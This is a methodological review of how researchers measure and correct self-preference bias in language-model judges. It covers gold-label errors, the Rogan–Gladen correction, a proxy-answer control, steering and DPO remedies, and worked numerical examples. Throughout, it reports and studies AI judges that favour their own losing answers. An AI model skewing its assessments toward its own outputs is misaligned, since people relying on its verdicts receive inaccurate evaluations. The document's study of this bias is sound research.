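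The paper's main result is that three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the illegitimate choices. But the two contrastive vectors also reversed 93% and 87% of the legitimate ones. In the 100-item example, the aware contrastive vector would correct about 16 mistakes and introduce about 55. All four vectors would make the judge less accurate.

DPO corrected only about half the illegitimate choices, but it is the only remedy in the table that would not clearly make this judge worse, since it would correct about eight choices and make about eight others wrong. This result may be optimistic, because the researchers trained the model on examples from all three cells and do not mention a separate test set.

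The figures for the warning prompt are hard to believe because they imply that the judge kept all of its illegitimate choices and reversed all of its legitimate ones, choosing the worse summary almost every time. To do this, it would have to distinguish the better summary from the worse one. The 88% and 100% may instead be the shares of verdicts that stayed the same. The warning would then have had very little effect, which is more plausible, and the last column would show 75 instead of 3.

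Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors are unstable. They suggest that a single direction in the activations at least partly represents illegitimate self-preference, and that legitimate self-preference and unbiased agreement involve other directions or a more complex pattern. They also say position bias may have interfered with the contrastive vectors.

The contrastive vectors may simply have weakened the judge's tendency to choose its own summary, without affecting its ability to tell when that choice was justified. A vector that only pushed the judge towards the comparison model's summary would reverse all of its self-choices, legitimate or not, and leave unbiased agreements unchanged. The contrastive vectors came close to this pattern, reversing nearly all the self-choices of both kinds and less than a quarter of the agreements.

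The average self-choice probability would not reveal this problem, because a remedy can bring the average to the right level by reversing correct verdicts. Barzdukas and colleagues also report that steering moved the average towards the gold win rate. In the earlier example with 16 mistakes in each direction, the judge's self-choice rate matched the gold win rate exactly, although almost a third of its verdicts were wrong.

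Yang and colleagues ask the judge to compare answers on several separate qualities before deciding, and report that this reduces self-preference bias by 31.5% on average. They measure the bias only on pairs of roughly equal quality, so the figure doesn't show whether the judge still chooses its own answer when that answer is clearly better.

A full test would measure how many verdicts a remedy reverses in each of the four cells, and how often the judge agrees with the gold vote overall before and after. It would also need reliable gold votes, particularly in the illegitimate cell, where human annotators agreed with Barzdukas and colleagues' gold votes only 43.8% of the time. If the gold vote on such an item is wrong, a remedy that reverses the judge's choice replaces a correct verdict with a mistake.

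## How errors in the gold labels distort the measure

The gold vote stands in for the true quality of an answer, but it is sometimes wrong. Barzdukas and colleagues had people check 283 of their panel's decisions on news summaries. People agreed with the gold vote much less often on some kinds of item than on others.

| Items | People agreed with the gold vote |
|---|---|
| All 283 | 80.2% |
| Unbiased agreement | 90.5% |
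| Legitimate self-preference | 84.7% |
| Illegitimate self-preference | 43.8% |

Each item had only two summaries, so anyone who disagreed with the gold vote on an illegitimate item agreed with the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. People therefore preferred Llama's own summary on 56.2% of the items that count as evidence of its bias.

Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that the labels are a reasonable proxy for human preference overall. They call the 43.8% figure an important limitation and attribute it to the panel's difficulty with ambiguous cases, which matter most for self-preference.

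The paper does not report how many items were in each cell. If the three cells make up all 283 items, the percentages imply that about 31 to 62 of them were illegitimate. With so few items, the 95% margin of error is 12 to 17 percentage points, so the true rate of agreement could be above one half.

### Why disagreements have the least reliable labels

Ambiguity may partly explain the low figure, but it would be low even if every item were equally hard. The illegitimate cell contains only items on which the judge and the gold vote disagree. One of them must be wrong on each item, so selecting these items also selects many of the gold vote's mistakes.

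Suppose an unbiased judge and the gold vote are each right on 80% of items, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens on 32% of items (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). Let a be the true win rate, the share of items on which the judge's own answer really is better. An item can enter the illegitimate cell in two ways:

- The other answer is better, the gold vote is right and the judge is wrong. The probability is (1 − a) × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16 × (1 − a).
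- The judge's own answer is better, the gold vote is wrong and the judge is right. The probability is a × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16 × a.

The two add up to 0.16 whatever the value of a. The share of these items on which the gold vote is right is therefore:

0.16 × (1 − a) / 0.16 = 1 − a

Barzdukas and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the comparison model because it summarises about as well as Llama, so *a* may be close to one half. The gold vote would then be right on 50% of the illegitimate items and 94% of the items in each of the other two cells. Selection alone can therefore produce one low figure and two high ones. The observed figure for the illegitimate items, 43.8%, is within the margin of error of 50%.

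The low figure is therefore weak evidence that the disputed summaries were especially ambiguous or that the panel judges poorly. The result doesn't show that Llama is unbiased, because it depends on two assumptions that probably fail here. The errors are unlikely to be independent, and an 8-billion-parameter model is probably a less accurate judge than a panel that includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

If the judge were right on only 70% of items and a were one half, the gold vote would be right on 63% of the illegitimate items. Bias would also raise the figure, to 68% for a judge that chose its own answer on 95% of the items where that answer was better and 50% of those where it was worse. Human mistakes would pull these figures towards one half, but not below it. The observed figure is therefore lower than expected from a weak judge or a biased one. The cell is small, so chance could explain the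 difference, but so could a preference that the gold judges share with one another and not with people.

The check has no results for unrecognized merit, so the most useful comparison can't be made. In the example, an unbiased judge produces equal numbers of unrecognized-merit and illegitimate items, each 16% of the total. If people confirmed many more mistakes in the judge's favour than against it, on answers of about equal quality, that would be good evidence of bias.

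### The effect on the gap

Suppose the gold vote is wrong on a share e of items, whichever answer is better. It then goes to the judge's own answer on most of the items where that answer is better, and on a few where it is worse:

gold win rate = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If the true win rate is 70% and the gold labels have an error rate of 20%, the gold win rate is 0.56 + 0.06, or 62%. A faultless judge chooses its own answer 70% of the time, so it appears to be biased towards itself by 8 points. If the true win rate is 30% and the error rate is the same, the gold win rate is 38%, and the faultless judge appears to be biased against itself by 8 points. In general, a faultless judge has an apparent bias of e × (2a − 1), where e is the error rate and a is the true win rate.

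The next table uses an error rate of 20%. The last column is the faultless judge's ILSP, its self-choice rate on items where the gold vote goes to the other answer.

| True win rate | Gold win rate | Gap of a faultless judge | ILSP of a faultless judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | +16 points | 69% |
| 70% | 62% | +8 points | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 30% | 38% | −8 points | 10% |
| 10% | 26% | −16 points | 3% |

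The model in the table that writes the best answers appears to favor its own answers when they are worse, although all its choices are correct. Label errors alone could therefore make ILSP rise with ability on open-ended tasks. On AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues found that ILSP fell as the Qwen models grew, so label errors cannot have caused that trend.

An unbiased judge's own mistakes also pull its self-choice rate towards 50%. If it is wrong on a share j of items, the gap is:

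gap = (j − e) × (1 − 2a)

The gap disappears when the judge and the gold vote are equally accurate. A weak writer appears biased towards itself if it judges less accurately than the gold vote, which is the problem with guessing described earlier. A strong writer also appears biased if it judges more accurately, which is a risk whenever researchers test a new model with an older panel.

Errors in the gold labels distort the measure least when the two models are evenly matched. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had two such models, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judge each other's answers, their DBG scores were 14.6 and 12.4. Assuming that the gold vote is wrong 20% of the time changes the scores only to 13.7 and 13.3.

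The sum of these two scores does not depend on the gold labels. Both models judged the same answers, so any label error that lowers one model's gold win rate raises the other's by the same amount. The models chose their own answers 66.0% and 61.0% of the time, so their scores must add up to 66.0 + 61.0 − 100 = 27.0 points. Label errors could change only how those points are divided between the models.

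### Preferences that the gold judges share

Gold judges may also make more mistakes in one direction than in the other. Two rates describe this. Sensitivity is the share of items on which the gold vote goes to the judge's own answer when that answer is better. Specificity is the share on which it goes to the other answer when the other is better. The formula becomes:

gold win rate = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity)

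Gold-label errors can distort the measure even when the true win rate is 50%. Suppose the gold judges prefer the comparison model's formal tone, so that their sensitivity is 70% and their specificity is 90%. The gold win rate is then 40%, and a faultless judge appears biased towards itself by 10 points. If the gold judges prefer the tested judge's tone instead, the two rates swap and the gold win rate is 60%, which would hide a real bias of 10 points.

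Adding gold judges would not remove a preference they all share, but combining their votes differently might. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows that a majority vote can fall short of the best possible rule when hidden factors influence all the judges. *CARE* (2026) proposes a rule that treats qualities such as length and formality as such factors. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other biases, such as a preference for answers that appeal to authority, may have affected their results.

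The tested judge may also share the gold judges' taste. Suppose people prefer the tested judge's answers to another model's on 50% of items, the gold judges prefer them on 60%, and the tested judge itself prefers them on 65%. The gap is 5 points against the gold vote and 15 against people. All 15 points matter to someone who wants the judge to predict human preferences. The 5-point gap shows only whether the judge treats its own answers differently than other models do.

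### Human labels, unanimous panels and checkable tasks

The cheapest way to use human labels is to collect them only where the judge and the gold vote disagree, which is 320 items in 1,000 in the example with 80% accuracy. But people need to check both kinds of disagreement. Suppose the true win rate is 50%, so the unbiased judge has 160 illegitimate choices, 160 cases of unrecognized merit and a gap of zero. Checking only the illegitimate choices moves 80 gold labels to the judge's own answer. The gold win rate rises to 58%, and the judge now seems to underrate itself by 8 points. Checking the cases of unrecognized merit as well moves 80 other labels in the opposite direction and returns the gap to zero. The judge and the gold vote also make the same mistake on 40 items, which people would find only by checking items on which the two agree.

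Requiring a panel of gold judges to be unanimous doesn't remove the errors they all share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for this equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), where n is the number of judges. Among the most capable judges, the correlation was 0.56. With that correlation, three gold judges would be equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports about 2.2 effective votes from nine judges.

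*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that majority votes were most accurate when they combined the most capable models with open-weight ones. However, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not by itself make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

Tasks with checkable answers come closest to removing label errors, but some can remain. For mathematics, Roytburg and colleagues required an exact match with the answer key, which could reject a correct answer written in a different form. Even a small error rate matters when the judge's own answers rarely lose. If those answers truly win 95% of the time and 1% of labels are wrong, a faultless judge would have an ILSP of 16%.

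### Correcting the gold win rate

If researchers know how often the gold vote errs in each direction, they can solve the label-error formula for the true win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Applied to a gold vote, it is:

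corrected win rate = (gold win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Comparing the gold vote with human labels on a sample of the items gives the vote's sensitivity and specificity. In the earlier example, both are 0.80 and the gold win rate is 0.62. The corrected win rate is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. This is the true value, so the faultless judge's gap returns to zero.

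This formula uses sensitivity and specificity, which measure how often the gold vote matched a given human choice. The percentages from Barzdukas and colleagues measure the reverse, how often people agreed with a given gold vote, so they cannot be used directly.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected win rate as:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

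Here p is the gold win rate on n items, θ (theta) is the corrected win rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. People have labelled m₁ items on which the judge's own answer is better and m₀ on which the other answer is better. With 1,000 items and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected win rate in the example is 70%, with a 95% margin of about ±11 points. The correction removes an 8-point error, which is smaller than the remaining margin.

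Lee and colleagues tested the correction on win rates from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, human votes as the truth, and a tenth of the votes used for calibration. It reduced the error for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, and many published DBG scores are much smaller.

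The same human labels could instead estimate the win rate directly. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, the corrected estimate can be more precise than this direct estimate only if the gold vote is right at least 85% of the time, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity. This holds even with unlimited model-judged items. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the criterion, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. If a panel is right about 80% of the time, a researcher with 283 human labels on randomly chosen items would do better to use those labels alone, which would give the true win rate to within about 6 points.

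Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, which needs no separate error rates:

corrected win rate = gold win rate − mean of (gold label − human label)

Each label is 1 if it favours the judge's own answer and 0 if it favours the other. If the judge's win rate on the labelled sample is 8 points lower under the gold vote than under human labels, the correction adds 8 points to the gold win rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples. However, it requires people to label a random sample. For example, every gold label in the illegitimate cell is 0, so using only the human labels from that cell in Barzdukas and colleagues' check would add an implausible 56 points.

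Rogan–Gladen is practical because researchers can calibrate it on one set of answers and reuse the result on another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's classification of 65,704 pairs. Both that paper and Lee and colleagues state that the reuse is valid only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Existing results for gold judges contradict this assumption. When Chen, Wang and colleagues checked two Llama models, the gold vote differed from the annotators' choice on 26% of response pairs. If the gold vote were wrong that often on every pair of models, whichever response was better, no gold win rate could exceed 74%, but QwQ-32B's was 92.4%. The gold vote must therefore be more accurate on some pairs of models than on others, unless most of the 26% were the annotators' mistakes.

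An estimate corrected with a reused calibration that doesn't fit can be less accurate than the raw estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration put it 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

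The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction, was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. A refined form of prediction-powered inference, calibrated on each model separately, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap at 14.9 points.

A study of self-preference would therefore need a new random sample of human labels for each pair of models. Roytburg and colleagues, who call for human gold labels in future work, tested 16 pairings of judge and comparison model on AlpacaEval. Collecting 200 labels per pairing would require 3,200 human judgements, plus any repeat votes to catch annotators' mistakes.

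## Testing the judge on another model's losing answer

Even with perfect gold labels, a judge could choose its own losing answers because the items are hard for it, rather than because it wrote the answers. A model tends to write the worse answer on items that are hard for it, and it may judge those items badly too. Roytburg and colleagues presented a control for this at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They ask the judge about another model's losing answer and compare that verdict with the judge's verdict on its own losing answer.

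### Why losing items are hard to judge

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its answer, "Sydney", loses to a comparison model's answer, "Canberra". When the first model judges the two answers, it will probably choose "Sydney". It would probably do the same if a third model had written "Sydney", so its choice doesn't show that it favours its own writing.

Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who cannot answer an exam question, then sees it again as multiple choice and may guess or rely on superficial clues. They call the problem evaluator uncertainty. The term covers any poor judgement that would occur no matter who wrote the answers, even when the judge is certain, as in the Sydney example. ILSP is the mean probability that a judge chooses its own answer on items where the gold vote goes to the other answer, and it mixes such poor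 judgement with self-preference.

### Replacing the judge's answer

The control has six steps:

1. Take an item on which the judge's answer lost to the comparison model's answer, according to the gold vote or an answer key.
2. Find other models whose answers to the same item also lost to that comparison answer. These are the proxy answers.
3. Show the judge its own answer beside the comparison answer in both orders, and average the probabilities of choosing its own.
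4. Keep the item and the comparison answer, put a proxy answer in place of the judge's own, and ask the same judge again in both orders.
5. If there are several proxy answers, average the judge's probabilities for them.
6. Subtract the probability for the proxy answers from the probability for the judge's own answer.

The result for each item is the extra probability that the judge gives its own losing answer:

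surplus = P(own answer over comparison answer) − P(proxy answer over comparison answer)

The next table gives four invented items.

| Item | Own losing answer | Proxy answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The judge's ILSP is 55%, but it gives other models' losing answers 50%, so the surplus is only 5 points. A paired t-test then checks whether the mean surplus is larger than chance would produce:

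t = mean surplus / √(variance of the surplus / N)

N is the number of items. Here the variance is 0.005, so t is 0.05 / 0.035, or 1.4, which is too small to be statistically significant with four items. With the same mean and variance on 100 items, t would be 7.1, which is highly significant. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the question and the comparison answer are the same on both sides of the subtraction. The test is one-sided, so it can detect a preference for the judge's own answers but not a preference against them.

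A judge that always guesses gives both kinds of answer about 0.50 and has a surplus of zero, so it no longer looks biased.

### Results from four repeated studies

Roytburg and colleagues repeated experiments from four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets:

- the mathematics, knowledge and programming tasks of Chen, Wei and colleagues
- the instructions, translations and truthfulness questions of Chen, Wang and colleagues, with the published answers and gold votes
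- the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues
- the reading-comprehension questions of Mahbub and Feng

The paper reports 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. The main results cover 54 combinations of judge and dataset, with 23,399 losing examples, so the larger total presumably includes other comparisons. The next table shows eight of the 54 combinations. Its figures for the proxy answers are the published ILSP minus the published surplus.

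| Judge | Dataset | Own losing answers (ILSP) | Proxy answers | Surplus (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 100.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 | 46.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 68.9% |
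| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 167.4% |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 148.3% |

Qwen2.5-0.5B gave every losing answer a probability of about one half, whichever model wrote it. Qwen2.5-32B had a much lower ILSP, but it gave its own losing answers more than twice the probability it gave the proxies'. Ranking these two judges for self-preference by ILSP would therefore put them in the wrong order. GPT-4 preferred other models' losing summaries to its own by a wide margin, which neither uncertainty nor self-preference would explain.

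The control also helps explain why a judge's ILSP depends so much on the comparison model. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 99.6% when the right answer came from Llama-3.2-1B, but only 30.9% when it came from GPT-4o. It gave the proxies' wrong answers 87.4% and 19.2%, so the surplus was 12.2 points against Llama-3.2-1B and 11.7 against GPT-4o. Most of the difference therefore came from how convincing the right answer was. The surplus is not this stable for every judge. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 8.5 points against Llama-3.2-1B and 23.5 against GPT-4o.

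Some earlier evidence of self-preference survives the proxy control. When Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the same pairs of their AlpacaEval answers, each overrated its own, although the gold votes split almost evenly. With the control, Gemma's surplus against Llama was 21.9 points and Llama's against Gemma was 14.8.

The control can reveal a preference even when the DBG score is close to zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a DBG score of only +0.2 against its version without post-training, but its surplus on the items it lost was 11.6 points.

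### What 89.6%, 51% and 44% refer to

Roytburg and colleagues write that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. The figure comes from the relative reduction in each combination of judge and dataset:

relative reduction = (ILSP − surplus) / ILSP

For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the reduction is (62.0 − 19.3) / 62.0, or 68.9%. The unweighted average over the 50 combinations other than news summaries is 89.5%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. Including the four news-summary combinations would raise it to 93.5%. Sixteen of the 50 reductions exceed 100% because the judge preferred the proxy answers in those cases. Counting each as 100% would lower the average to 85.4%.

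A more serious problem is that the percentage is a share of the bias only if all of ILSP counts as bias, including the 50% that a judge would reach by guessing. ILSP minus the surplus is the probability that the judge gives the proxy answers, so the relative reduction is that probability divided by the one for the judge's own answers. An average of 89.6% means that judges gave other models' losing answers about nine tenths of the probability they gave their own.

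For example, a judge that gives its own losing answers 60% and other models' 50% has a relative reduction of 83%, but it still favours itself by 10 points. Averages in percentage points are easier to interpret. Across the same 50 combinations, judges gave their own losing answers 38.8% and the proxies' 34.0%, a difference of 4.8 points.

The conference page describes the 89.6% figure in two other ways. In the abstract, Roytburg and colleagues write that the results that remain significant cover 89.6% of "total self-preference probability mass". In the summary for general readers, they write that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. The results table supports neither description.

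The 51% is the share of results that remain statistically significant. In the table, 28 of the 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset (52%) have a significant positive surplus. The conference abstract calls these combinations "examples", which could suggest individual questions.

The 44% is supposed to be the share of experiments that should show no bias or a negative one. It matches the 22 of 50 combinations, again without the news summaries, that have no significant positive surplus. But a surplus can be well above zero without being significant. Qwen2.5-7B had a surplus of 9.4 points on MATH500, but with only 29 losing items the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Only 17 of the 50 combinations (34%) have a surplus of zero or less.

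Some p-values may also be too small. The table lists 1,476 losing examples for Qwen2.5-0.5B on AlpacaEval, but the original experiment had only 500 items. The count therefore seems to include the same item several times, probably once for each proxy. If the t-test also counted these repeats separately, it treated repeated judgements of one item as independent evidence. Averaging the proxies first, as the paper describes, would avoid this.

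In later work, Chae and colleagues cite the result as showing that uncertainty accounts for almost 90% of observed self-preference, while *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) says that about half of the reported cases survive the test. The second description is closer to what the table supports.

### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

Roytburg and colleagues also tested the uncertainty explanation more directly, using the entropy of the judge's choice. If p is the probability of choosing one of the two answers, the entropy is:

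entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when the judge gives both answers 0.50, and it falls towards zero as the judge becomes more certain.

The researchers calculated each judge's average entropy on its own losing answers and on the proxy answers. The two averages were strongly correlated (0.85) across judges and datasets. They conclude that a judge's confidence does not change when its own answer is removed from the comparison, and that self-preference is therefore unlikely to cause the uncertainty.

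This is weaker evidence against self-preference than it may seem, because entropy does not show which answer the judge prefers. Probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 both have an entropy of 0.72 bits. A judge that gave its own losing answers 0.80 and the proxies' 0.20 would have a surplus of 60 points but the same entropy in both cases.

A second comparison supports the idea that losing items are harder to judge. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges were less certain on items they had lost than on items they had won. The average difference was 0.25 bits on TruthfulQA, but almost zero on reading comprehension and slightly negative on news summaries. The correlation between this difference and ILSP was only 0.25, so it explains about 6% of the variation in ILSP. Confident mistakes may be part of the reason the correlation is weak. When Qwen2.5-72B gave 87.4% to other models' wrong answers, it chose badly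 with little uncertainty.

### Reasoning before the verdict, tested again

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with the proxy control, asking five judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The next table shows the averages for these five judges, calculated from the published results.

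| Dataset | ILSP without reasoning | ILSP with reasoning | Surplus without reasoning | Surplus with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 37.8% | 36.9% | +2.1 | +8.5 |
| MMLU | 56.3% | 60.2% | +12.8 | +2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 30.9% | 28.7% | +4.8 | +2.1 |

The surplus fell in 11 of the 15 combinations and rose in four. Most of the increase in mathematics came from Qwen2.5-14B, which rose from −2.8 to +18.4 points, and Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from +9.4 to +18.9.

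Roytburg and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps inconsistently, and write that self-preference rose on MMLU. ILSP rose on MMLU for four of the five judges, but the surplus fell for all five. The judges gave the proxies' wrong answers 57.6% on average with reasoning, up from 43.5% without it. With reasoning, they were worse at rejecting wrong answers in general but favoured their own less.

The items also changed between the two conditions. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had 145 losing examples without reasoning and 887 with it. Its own answers and the proxies' may be more alike on the added items. A cleaner test would have each judge assess the same answers with and without reasoning.

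### How well the proxy answers match

The control assumes that the judge's answer and the proxy answer deserve the same probability, but the gold vote shows only that both lost. If the judge's answer lost narrowly and the proxy answer lost badly, a fair judge would give its own answer a higher probability, and the surplus would include that difference even though it isn't self-preference.

The direction of this error probably depends on the judge. A strong judge's proxies will often be weaker than it is, which would create a positive surplus. Weak judges would often have the opposite problem, a negative surplus caused by stronger proxies. This could explain why Roytburg and colleagues still find, after applying the control, that larger models favour themselves more.

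In one check, each judge's win rate had a correlation of 0.85 with the average win rate of its proxies, so strong judges usually have strong proxies. In another, the result did not change with the number of proxies per item. But neither check compares the losing answers themselves, and models with the same win rate can lose by different amounts.

The negative results suggest that some matches were poor. Poor judgement alone should produce a surplus close to zero, but in 13 of the 54 combinations it was so far below zero that a test in the opposite direction would have been significant. These 13 include all four results for news summaries. GPT-4's proxies there were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are all newer than GPT-4 and may have written better summaries. If a mismatch can lower the surplus by 20 points, a mismatch in the other direction could raise it by as much.

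Researchers could check this by giving the same comparisons to uninvolved judges. Suppose a judge scores its own losing answers 20 points higher than the proxies' losing answers. If uninvolved judges also score that judge's answers 15 points higher, only the remaining 5 points suggest self-preference.

#### The same wrong answer

On tasks with an answer key, the judge's losing answer and the proxy's are both wrong, but they may be wrong in different ways. A judge that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia would prefer its own "Sydney" to the correct "Canberra", but might reject a proxy's "Melbourne". The judge's own wrong answer always matches its mistaken belief, while a proxy's does so only some of the time.

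Suppose a judge gives 0.80 to wrong answers that match its belief and 0.30 to other wrong answers. Suppose also that 60% of the proxy answers match, which is about the rate at which Kim and colleagues found that models shared wrong answers on one leaderboard. The proxy answers then average 0.60 (0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30). The judge's own wrong answers match its belief and get 0.80, so it has a surplus of 20 points without favouring its own writing, about the same as Qwen2.5-72B's surplus on MMLU.

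Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only proxies that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. In a separate test, they kept only the two proxies closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The next table gives the surplus in percentage points, averaged across mathematics, knowledge and programming, for five of their eleven judges.

| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
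|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 | −4.1 | +3.2 |

Llama-3.3-70B and the two larger Qwen judges still favoured their own answers over proxies that reached the same wrong conclusion. Their surpluses were at least three standard errors above zero, so a shared mistaken belief cannot fully account for the preference. These judges may have found their own explanations familiar or more convincing. None of the other eight judges had a positive surplus in this test.

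Matching on accuracy gives weaker results. Only Qwen2.5-72B's surplus is still distinguishable from zero, and barely, with a standard error of 3.8 points. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore come from comparing strong judges with weaker proxies, although using only two proxies also makes the estimates less precise.

Roytburg and colleagues write that only two judges' results changed sign under these alternatives, but their table shows four. The column for all proxies also differs from the main results. Gemma-2-27B averages −6.8 points across the three tasks in that column, compared with +3.6 in the main results. The checks are better evidence of self-preference in a few large judges than of the exact size of the effect.

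#### Related proxies

A proxy from the judge's own family may write in a similar style or make similar mistakes. If the judge favours that style too, subtracting the proxy's probability removes part of the preference researchers want to measure. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies that found judges favoured related models.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis without proxies from the judge's own provider. The average surplus rose only slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 points. A rise would be expected if those proxies had masked some self-preference. The surplus could still have changed more for individual judges.

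If many unrelated models share a style that the judge rates highly, the control will also subtract the judge's preference for that style. This is correct for testing whether the judge favours its own answers in particular. It is less useful for checking a leaderboard, where the judge's own answers could still benefit from the shared style.

#### The same gold labels

The control uses the gold vote to identify both the judge's losing answers and the proxies'. Label errors cancel only if they affect both groups equally. If the errors are independent and occur at a rate of 20%, a faultless judge whose own answers truly win 70% of the time would have an ILSP of 37%. If a proxy's answers truly win 50% of the time, the same judge would choose 20% of that proxy's supposedly losing answers. Label errors alone would therefore give the judge a surplus of 17 points.

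The agreement among gold judges that Roytburg and colleagues report cannot rule this out. This is much less of a concern for the surpluses on mathematics, knowledge and programming, because those tasks have answer keys.

### Tests with other controls

Later studies have tested self-preference using controls other than the proxy test. Chae and colleagues had judges score lists of story elements that models had selected but not written. They estimated how much higher judges scored their own selections after allowing for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. The difference was 0.18 points on a seven-point scale with all ten judges, but 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) without the two that gave almost everything the same scores. This supports the idea that poor judges can create apparent self-preference, but it can't rule out that judges prefer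 their own writing style.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) kept the text fixed and changed who assessed it. Four models decided whether to accept corrections to their own drafts, and the study compared their decisions with those of a model that had not written the draft. A program had verified the corrections. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the study did not detect self-preference. But it could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and the average surplus in the proxy test was less than half that.

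Comparisons with outside judges point the other way. Ansari and colleagues found that all eight of their medical judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked those same answers. Because the answer stays the same, this method needs no matching proxy and avoids comparing a good losing answer with a bad one. However, it cannot show whether a judge overrates an answer because the judge wrote it or because the same medical errors affected both the answer and the ranking.

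*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, adds human labels to this kind of comparison. It measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same difference for six control judges. If people prefer the related model on 50% of items, the judge on 62% and the control judges on 57%, the result is 12 − 7 = 5 points. Most results were positive. The subtraction removes the effect of preferences that language models share with one another but not with people. However, a judge that is worse than the control judges at assessing a language or task could still appear to favour related models.

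## Equal-quality pairs, error rates, regression and rubrics

The proxy-answer control holds quality fixed by comparing a judge's losing answer with another model's. Researchers have also compared a judge's mistakes on its wins and losses, used regression to estimate the effect of quality, selected pairs of equal quality, and split the judgement into yes-or-no criteria. These methods can disagree about the same judge because each removes only some of the causes of a high self-choice rate.

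### Error rates on wins and losses

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* borrows its measure from research on fairness in automated decisions. A program that selects job applicants meets a standard called equal opportunity if it accepts qualified applicants from two groups equally often. For a language-model judge, the two groups are its own answers and other models' answers, and an answer is "qualified" if people preferred it:

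bias = P(judge chooses its own, given that people prefer its own) − P(judge chooses the other, given that people prefer the other)

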